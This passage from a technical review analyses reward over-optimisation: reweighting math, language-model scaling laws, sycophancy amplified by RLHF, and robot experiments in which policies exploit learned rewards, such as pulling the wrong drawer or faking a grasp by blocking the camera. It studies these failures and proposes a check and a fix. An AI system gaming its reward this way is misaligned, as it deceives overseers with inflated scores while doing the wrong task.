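The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is optimal, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives $r(\tau) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting this in place of $r(\tau)$ in the objective makes $\pi_0$ cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

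The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for every policy $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi_\beta$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies $Z$ and every exponentiated reward by the same factor. If one rollout scores 0.05 more than another, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of $e^{0.05/\beta}$. That factor is 1.1 at $1/\beta = 2$ and about 12 at $1/\beta = 50$, so scoring errors that have little effect under a strong penalty can determine the outcome under a weak one. Korbak and colleagues point out that with no penalty, the best policy produces only the top-scoring output. This happens even when the reward is perfect, but a learned reward may give its top score to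 a bad output by mistake.

### Which outcomes become more frequent

Rollouts can be grouped into outcomes, such as "opened the middle drawer" and "opened another drawer". If an outcome $c$ has a share $p_0(c)$ of the starting policy's rollouts, its share after optimisation is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

When optimisation is weak, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The share is then approximately

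$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left(1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ is the mean over all rollouts. Under weak optimisation, then, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its mean reward exceeds the overall mean. The true reward appears nowhere in the condition. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived it for language models that agree with a user's false beliefs, and Luo and colleagues applied it to robots and tested it in training.

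Suppose a starting policy opens the middle drawer in 20% of its rollouts and another drawer in 15%, and fails in some other way in the remaining 65%. Every success has a learned reward of 0.65, every wrong-object failure 0.60, and every other failure 0.15. The overall mean is 0.32. At $1/\beta = 2$ the calculation is:

| Outcome | Starting share | Reward | Share × $e^{2r}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
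| Success | 20% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 35% |
| Wrong-object failure | 15% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 24% |
| Other failure | 65% | 0.15 | 0.88 | 42% |

The reward model ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet wrong-object failures increase by more than half during optimisation. These failures score a little less than successes but far more than the other failures, which make up most of the starting policy's rollouts. Optimisation therefore replaces some of the low-scoring failures with wrong-object failures as well as successes.

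The overall mean is the right comparison only if the policy can exchange any outcome for any other, and Luo and colleagues note that some policies cannot. If this robot could learn which drawer to pull but not how to pull more reliably, it could exchange wrong-object failures only with successes. The mean over those two outcomes is 0.63, so wrong-object failures, at 0.60, would become rarer.

A behaviour's average score can also hide a few very high scores. Shapira and colleagues show that the exact change in a behaviour's frequency depends on the behaviour's covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$, which gives increasing weight to the highest scores as optimisation strengthens. Suppose 90% of the wrong-object failures score 0.15, like other failures, and the remaining 10% score 0.95. Their mean is then 0.23, below the overall mean of 0.26, and weak optimisation ($1/\beta = 1$) reduces them from 15%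 to 14.7% of rollouts. At $1/\beta = 10$ they make up 60% of rollouts, although a developer who compared only the means would have expected them to decline.

Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect with best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. This method isolates the effect of reweighting because it selects among existing answers without training the model. For each of many prompts containing a false belief, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher mean reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, increasing $n$ made the chosen answer more likely to agree with the false belief, while on the remaining prompts it made agreement less likely.

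### Errors that grow with success and errors that replace it

A second version of the reward model raises the reward for a wrong-object failure from 0.60 to 0.70, slightly above the reward for a success, and changes nothing else. The table compares the two versions as optimisation strengthens.

| $1/\beta$ | Success, wrong object at 0.60 | Wrong-object failure, at 0.60 | Success, wrong object at 0.70 | Wrong-object failure, at 0.70 |
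|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 35% | 24% | 33% | 27% |
| 10 | 68% | 31% | 44% | 55% |
| 50 | 94% | 6% | 10% | 90% |

At $1/\beta = 2$ the two reward models produce similar policies. Success has risen by more than half under both, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would be pleased with either. Errors grow alongside success in this range because both replace failures that score much lower.

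Once few low-scoring failures remain, further optimisation mainly shifts probability among the high-scoring outcomes. An outcome becomes more likely only while its reward exceeds the current policy's mean reward, which rises throughout training. When the wrong object scores 0.70, success peaks at 46% near $1/\beta = 7$ and drops below its starting level at about $1/\beta = 33$. This fall in success while the mean learned reward climbs from 0.33 towards 0.70 is the classical form of over-optimisation.

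When the wrong object scores 0.60, the success rate never falls. Wrong-object failures peak at about a third of rollouts near $1/\beta = 7$, then decline as successes replace them. Stronger optimisation would therefore fix this reward model's error but make the other one's much worse. The effect depends on which outcome scores highest, which can't be determined from the success rate early in training.

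### Measured curves for language models

Researchers first measured the classical fall in true reward carefully in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed a true reward that was easy to query, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against these smaller models, and tracked the gold score.

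The gold score rose at first and later fell. They described it as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, with separate formulas for best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each formula. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

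Larger reward models had a smaller $b$ and so withstood more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings.

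"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" proposes separate causes for the two coefficients. Independent noise in the learned reward makes some of the apparent improvement illusory. If the noise and the gold reward are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in learned reward is real. The gold reward would still rise with the learned one, so noise of this kind can't make it fall. The paper attributes most of the fall to behaviour outside the reward model's training data. For example, a model that has learned that longer answers are better may keep rewarding extra length well after it stops helping.

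*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula for the earlier reinforcement-learning curves fits these methods too.

Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, they prove that in a simplified model the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

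$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The best of $n$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, and picking it gives a KL divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so the gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$. The $\log M$ part limits how much of that gain the data can support. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting errors.

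Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward when the labels had no noise. It also implies that a small improvement takes much more data, since 500 times as many comparisons raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6. But their tests used best-of-$n$ and reweighted samples, so they haven't yet shown that the rule holds when a policy is trained. A robotics team also couldn't use the numbers from any of these language-model curves, because the coefficients depend on the reward model and the method of optimisation.

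### Can a reward be accurate enough to be safe?

One solution would be to require that no increase in learned reward ever reduces the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair of rewards unhackable. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward, but the learned reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, the pair is unhackable, because cleaning one more counted room always makes up for neglecting the kitchen.

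The guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else earns 0.1 under both rewards. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 in learned reward and 1 in true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies doesn't remove this condition.

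By this standard practically every learned reward is hackable, so the definition is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it is strict, because it counts any pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, even if training would never move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the drawer example with the wrong object at 0.70, the policy at $1/\beta = 50$ meets this definition because success has dropped to 10%. The policy at $1/\beta = 2$ does not, because success has risen, although wrong-object failures have nearly doubled. If opening the wrong drawer does damage, that damage counts under this definition only if the true reward includes it.

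A learned reward could also be judged by its average error on recorded data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between the best policy and the one optimised for the learned reward. Intuitively, an average over recorded data gives little weight to behaviour that the data barely cover, and optimisation can move the policy to that behaviour. Luo and colleagues cite the result as a reason to look beyond a reward model's accuracy.

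*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) works through such a case for language models. Good outputs have a true reward of 0, which the learned reward matches. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the learned reward gives them a small positive score. Suppose that score is 0.5 and the starting model produces a bad output once in 1,000 attempts. The mean squared error is only 0.002, and a developer who inspects 100 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing no bad ones. But after optimisation at $1/\beta = 20$, 96% of the model's outputs are bad.

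Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the regret, measured with the KL penalty included:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{1}{2\beta} \times C \times \operatorname{Var}(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{learned}})$$

The variance is the reward model's error on the labelled data, ignoring any constant offset. The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio between how often an optimised model produces an output and how often the labelled data contain it. This maximum is taken across models optimised for the learned reward, the true reward, and every blend of the two. In the numerical case, bad outputs become 957 times more common, so $C$ is at least 957 if the labels come from the starting model. A small error can therefore permit a large regret. If a robot reward model is trained mostly on successful demonstrations, its data cover most of the ways to fail poorly.

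### Where the formula stops applying

The reweighting formula multiplies the starting policy's probability of each rollout, so if that policy never hooks a drawer open with its elbow, the probability of that behaviour stays at zero. Real training can produce such new behaviour because a policy network uses the same parameters in many situations. An update that changes how the arm approaches a handle can also produce movements that no earlier rollout contained. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first-order description when they train a whole network. A prediction made from the starting policy's rollouts can't account for the reward model's errors on behaviour that first appears during training.

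The formula also assumes that a policy can freely change the probability of every rollout, but a robot controls only its actions. Suppose the robot sends the same commands twice, and the handle slips once by chance. Reweighting would make the lucky rollout more common, but no policy can do that without changing its commands. The formula is exact for a single-step choice, such as a complete answer from a language model, and for a robot whose actions have fully predictable results. In other cases, it can overstate how far a policy can shift its outcomes.

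Even when the formula correctly describes the best policy, training may not reach it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind many current methods. In its simplest form, the policy has one adjustable weight per outcome, and each update changes that weight in proportion to the outcome's current share times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean. The weights of common outcomes therefore tend to change faster. Suppose successes have a 17% share and a reward of 1, wrong-object failures a 70% share and a reward of 0.9, and other failures a 13% share and a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.80, so the formula predicts that successes will grow. But the update for successes is proportional to 0.17 × 0.20, or 0.034, while the update for wrong-object failures is proportional to 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.070.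 After the shares are rescaled to add up to 1, successes are slightly rarer, even though the mean reward has risen.

Huang and colleagues prove that the effect can be extreme, using a problem in which the starting policy finds the best answer at least one time in six. During training, the average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the best answer becomes exponentially small, and the algorithm needs exponentially many steps to recover it. This happens even with exact gradients and a correct reward, and a KL penalty tied to the starting policy doesn't prevent it. A robot may therefore settle on the wrong drawer even though its reward model scores the right one higher, because training has made it almost stop trying the right one.

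## Evidence that robot policies exploit learned rewards

An early example comes from 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on a reward learned from people's comparisons of short clips. OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned instead to hold its manipulator between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The error began with the human judgements, because the camera angle hid the gap between gripper and object, and the policy learned to exploit it. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

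*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) directly measured the gap between learned and true reward. In simulation, a Franka arm (a common research robot) had to push two objects to a goal region together instead of one at a time. A network learned a reward from 150 rankings by a simulated human. After 350 epochs of training against this reward, the policy scored highly on it, but its true success rate was still near zero. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded about 70% of the time, so the learning algorithm was capable of learning the task. The policy's perception didn't cause the failure either, because it received the exact positions of the objects and only the reward model worked from images. The researchers mapped which parts of the image influenced the reward network and found that it relied heavily on the arm and the background. Doubling the number of rankings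 helped only slightly.

### Learned rewards on physical robots

Liang and colleagues compared two reward models, Robometer and the smaller RoboReward, on a real Franka arm that had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. They started from π0, a large pre-trained robot policy that succeeded 20% of the time. They kept π0 fixed and used each reward model's scores to train a separate network that chose the random noise from which π0 generates its movements. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, success over 20 trials was 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward.

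The reward models also decided when an attempt was over. Each step carried a one-point penalty, partly offset by the model's score between 0 and 1, and the attempt ended when the model detected success or after 240 steps. A policy could therefore reduce its total penalty by triggering the detector early, whether or not the bowl was on the table. RoboReward often gave its top score when the arm handled another object. Of the 51 successes it detected during training, 45 were false. Robometer detected 18 successes, all of them real.

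On a two-stage task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob into a pot and then put the lid on. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often counted corn that had landed near the pot as a success. A false detection was even more valuable here because the penalty per step was two points in the first stage and one in the second. The policy trained with RoboReward kept dropping corn into various parts of the dish rack.

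The results clearly favour Robometer on these two tasks, although 20 trials per policy leave the exact gap uncertain. They also show that a policy can improve despite false rewards. On the bowl task, nearly nine in ten of RoboReward's detections were wrong, yet success rose by 35 percentage points. Liang and colleagues compared the reward models with each other and not with a true reward, so their experiment can't separate how much each reward helped the policy from how much it harmed it.

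Learned rewards can also fail by giving too little guidance. *SOLE-R1* (2026) distinguishes this from reward exploitation by comparing perceived success, as scored by the reward model, with true success. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy is exploiting the reward. If both are low, the reward model is correctly scoring the attempts as failures, but its scores are too flat or noisy to learn from. With general-purpose VLMs such as GPT-5 and Gemini, most failures came from exploitation, while the specialised model that *SOLE-R1* introduces more often failed by giving too little guidance. All the models missed brief events, misjudged objects partly out of view, and gave moderate scores when things were merely close together or lined up.

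A single model can both overrate failures and underrate successes. Lee and colleagues examined how Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, scored real rollouts. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened a drawer as instructed.

Rewarding failures appears to harm policies more than missing successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* tested this by changing only the wording of the instruction given to a VLM. On a task of picking up a can and placing it in a bin, the VLM wrongly rewarded 26.1% of unfinished clips under the original wording. Rewriting the instruction reduced that to zero but made the VLM miss 31.2% of real successes, up from none. Policies trained with the rewritten instruction still did better. On a real Franka arm learning to put a lid on a pot, rewriting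 the instruction raised success by about 20% after roughly 100 attempts and matched training on a hand-written success test. The VLM's error rates are probably optimistic because they come from the same few demonstrations that guided the rewriting, but the policies' success rates don't have this problem.

A reward model's accuracy on recorded rollouts does predict, to some extent, how well it trains policies. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested two reward models on about 10,000 rollouts from each of four suites of simulated tasks. Both did poorly on the Goal suite, where policies also improved least during training. Tasks in that suite share the same objects and differ in what the robot should do with them, so a reward model has to use the instruction. Liang and colleagues found that, on two simulated tasks, the versions of Robometer that ranked recorded rollouts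 better also trained policies faster. However, they measured only success, and a policy's success rate can rise while a particular kind of failure becomes more common.

### Successes and wrong-drawer failures rise together

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published an experiment designed to detect this. Their main task is the drawer task from the earlier examples, except that the upper drawer starts partly open. They count a wrong-object failure when the robot pulls the upper drawer at least another 20 mm and doesn't open the middle one far enough. The simulator records how far each drawer has moved, but the reward model doesn't receive those measurements.

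The robot used a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers in several steps into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. It succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and pulled the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts per run. At the end of each attempt, Robometer estimated the probability of success from eight video frames, and this estimate was the reward. In control runs, the reward was the distance the middle drawer had actually opened, divided by the required 54 mm.

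| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with the scoring and stopping rules from the bowl task | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures increased in every run that trained on a learned reward. With Robometer, they rose by 9.2 percentage points more than with the true reward (95% interval 5.4 to 13.0). Three more runs of each kind gave a similar result. The policies trained on Robometer and on the true reward had about the same KL divergence from the starting policy, so stronger optimisation doesn't explain the difference.

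The gain in success also looks less impressive because, across all eight runs with Robometer, about half of the additional successes came from rollouts in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled the upper one. With the true reward, the share was about a quarter.

The third row of the table shows that a reward model's accuracy on one task may not carry over to another. Robometer's success detector made no false detections in the bowl experiment. On drawer rollouts from a related experiment, the same detector with the same threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes.

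Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment from a second starting policy, which had already had some training against learned rewards. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures rose by 3.8. They compared 2,560 pairs of rollouts, each pair from the same test situation before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in some other way before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 95 attempts changed between success and wrong-object failure, 45 in one direction and 50 in the other. Training had therefore mostly replaced low-scoring failures with the two high-scoring outcomes, success and wrong-object failure, as the reweighting formula predicts.

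The effect also appeared on a physical Franka arm, where Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three trained on the true reward. The cabinet and cameras matched the simulated ones at full scale, and they did not train the policies further.

| Policy | Success in 120 trials | Wrong-object failures in 120 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
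| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each of the three Robometer policies pulled the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies. The difference between the two groups was 14.2 points, though the 95% interval was wide, at about 4 to 25. The hardware trials are good evidence that the tendency to pull the wrong drawer was not an artefact of the simulator, but they provide no direct evidence about training on the physical robot, where the reward model would have scored real images throughout.

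### Why the usual checks passed

An engineer would normally check whether a reward model separates successes from failures, and then whether the policy's success rate rises. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's rollouts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850. When the only failures counted were wrong-object failures, its AUROC was 0.539, little better than chance.

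Both numbers can be right because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. If $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{all failures}} = \lambda\, A_{\text{wrong object}} + (1-\lambda)\, A_{\text{other failures}}.$$

The starting policy failed 424 times, and 72 of those failures involved the wrong drawer, so $\lambda$ is 0.17. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for successes against the wrong-drawer failures and 0.914 for successes against the other 352. Its overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914, or 0.850. If Robometer had scored every wrong-drawer failure above every success, and done as well on the other failures, its overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. The overall figure mostly reflects the easy cases, in which the arm had opened nothing.

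In the experiment that began from the second starting policy, Robometer tended to score rollouts with the wrong drawer above successful ones. Across all the rollouts that Luo and colleagues collected in that experiment, the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures was 0.372, well below chance, although the overall AUROC was 0.813. Of the 16 highest-scoring rollouts, 13 were wrong-object failures.

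The success rate was no more informative, because a rise of 10.2 points looks like successful training. The problem is visible only by comparison with the control run, where the same algorithm trained on the true reward achieved a larger rise with hardly any increase in wrong-drawer openings. A team that needs a learned reward usually has no true reward with which to train such a control.

To find out what determined Robometer's scores, Luo and colleagues rescored recorded rollouts with different instructions. Attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.68 under the correct instruction and 0.75 when the instruction named the top drawer. Attempts that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60 under that same top-drawer instruction. Under the instruction "pick up the cup", average scores fell to 0.02 or less. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a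 cup, but it did not use the word specifying which drawer to open. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, it gave 4.91 out of 5 for opening the middle drawer and 4.83 for opening the top one.

This supports the explanation that reward models are poorly grounded in language, at least when distinguishing objects within a scene. Both models had trained on videos paired with wrong instructions, but evidently hadn't learned from them to tell one drawer from another. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

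### Predicting exploitation before training

If wrong-object failures become more common because they score higher than the attempts they replace, an engineer should be able to predict the increase from the starting policy's rollouts. Luo and colleagues tested this on a second simulated task and fixed their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube nearby was either blue or a slightly different red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy.

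This policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A decoy stack therefore took the place of a correct stack, not of some clumsier failure. Robometer happened to give higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube the robot used. This led to a separate prediction for each of three arrangements:

- With the near-red decoy in the favoured position, wrong-object stacks should increase. They rose from 20% to 69% of attempts, whereas training on the true reward eliminated them.
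- With the correct cube in the favoured position, they should not increase. They fell from 18% to zero.
- With the decoy in the favoured position but blue in half of the training attempts, they should again not increase. They fell from 18% to zero with both colours.

The third prediction is the most informative because the policy couldn't choose one position for blue decoys and another for red ones. Robometer gave blue decoy stacks very low scores, so the average score over both colours was higher for the correct cube's position, and training removed the error even for the near-red decoy. Applying the formula to each colour separately would have given the wrong answer for near-red. An engineer who uses this method therefore has to know which behaviours the policy can switch between, and that may be hard to judge for a large policy on an unfamiliar task.

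The increase to 69% also depends on an unusual starting policy. Half of its demonstrations showed how to stack the decoy, so later training only had to make an existing behaviour more frequent. A policy trained only on correct demonstrations might rarely make such an error for the reward model to reinforce.

Luo and colleagues turned the method into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on a fixed set of test situations.
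2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with the average score of the rollouts they could replace. If the wrong-object failures score higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check used 120 to 512 rollouts, about a tenth or less of the 5,040 in a training run. A simulator can label the rollouts automatically, and on a physical robot a person can label them from video. When Luo and colleagues scored videos of the starting policy on the real Franka arm, the average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 for all attempts, so the check would have flagged Robometer there too.

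The table shows the result of the check in all nine of their studies. The comparison is with all rollouts for the drawer task and with correct stacks for stacking. The re-rendered reward in two rows is their proposed fix.

| Task and reward | Average score of wrong-object failures | Average score of the comparison rollouts | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
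| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer with the bowl-task rules | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
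| Stacking, correct cube in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, near-red and blue decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% |

All nine predictions were correct, if an increase counts only when it is larger than the one produced by training on the true reward. Luo and colleagues made seven of the predictions before training; the exceptions are those for the two drawer studies that used the basic form of Robometer. The formula predicts the size of a change less reliably. In the main drawer study, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and the measured increase was about 10.

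A larger set of smaller experiments supports the method. They kept the diffusion policy fixed and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise sequences, a setup in which the formula is nearly exact. Across 26 settings, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. In the drawer experiments with Robometer, the measured change had a correlation of 0.80 with the difference between average scores, which the check uses, but only 0.10 with the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures.

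Some of these experiments also produced classical over-optimisation. In one drawer run, Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Robometer scored the wrong drawer above the right one in this setting. Training on the true reward from the same start produced 54 successes.

However, the nine studies are far from independent. They cover two tasks and one kind of policy, and eight of them use Robometer in some form. The check also finds only errors that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already makes. It would miss a trick that a robot first discovers halfway through training, like the fake grasp of 2017.

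Luo and colleagues also did not compare the same reward model across different robots. A second arm might pull the wrong drawer more often, or its body might hide the handles and change every score. The check's result for the first arm wouldn't show whether either problem occurs, so an engineer would have to repeat the check with rollouts from the second arm.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

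Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem, because successes and wrong-object failures increase together. Halfway through training in the drawer experiment from the second starting policy, success had risen by 3.1 points and wrong-object failures by 2.0. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" doesn't help either. The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes because, as Luo and colleagues had found, Robometer's scores depended little on which drawer the instruction named.

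One solution was to use the output of a small success classifier, trained on 384 labelled drawer rollouts, as the reward. Success rose by 15.8 points from the second starting policy, and wrong-object failures did not increase. However, someone has to label rollouts for every new task.

The re-rendered reward needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns to the moments when it recorded the eight frames. At each one, it moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its original position, leaves the robot and the named object as they were, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but pulled the upper one, the new frames show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed, so the attempt looks like a failure.

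On the drawer task, training with this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the physical Franka arm, the drawer policies trained with this reward pulled the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Both sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

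Two controls help to explain why this works. Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back did not fix the problem on either task, so the benefit came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm, reduced the drawer policy's successes from 88 to 25 of 512 rollouts. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer by at least 1 mm, so the rule withheld reward from nearly all of its good attempts.

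However, the repair also hides any disturbance to the other objects. A robot that opened the middle drawer and broke the upper one would receive full reward unless a separate penalty covered the damage. In these experiments, policies trained on the repaired reward disturbed the upper drawer about as often as those trained on the true reward, but neither reward discouraged this.

The method also depends on a simulator that can restore a past state, move selected objects and re-render the scene. The policies tested on hardware were trained entirely in simulation, so they relied on this too. A robot learning at a real cabinet has only the video of what happened, and would need another way to work out how the scene would have looked if the upper drawer hadn't moved.

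## Why a reward inferred from one robot can mislead another with different dynamics

Suppose a laboratory has recordings of one robot arm opening drawers and then buys a second arm, whose joints respond differently to the same commands. The laboratory could copy the first arm's policy, or it could use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward from the recordings and train the second arm on that. Many researchers expect the reward to transfer better, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this idea as a motivation for IRL. The argument has four premises:

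1. A policy chooses actions, and an action's effect depends on the robot, so a policy that works on one robot may fail on another.
2. The goal doesn't depend on the robot. The middle drawer should end up open whichever arm opens it.
3. Given a reward for the right goal, reinforcement learning can find the second robot's own way of reaching it.
4. Demonstrations by the first robot reveal that reward.

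Only the task part of the reward is the same for both robots, since penalties for torque and collisions depend on the body. But the most doubtful premise of reward transfer is that demonstrations reveal the reward, because many rewards explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms exclude this reward by assuming that the expert acts partly at random and chooses better actions more often. How often the expert chooses each action then indicates how much better one action is than another. Even with this assumption, many rewards fit the demonstrations equally well.

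### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this family in 1999, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain what it means for transfer. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential shaping replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

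where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The robot receives the discounted potential of each state when it enters and pays the potential back when it leaves. Over a whole rollout, nearly all of these terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

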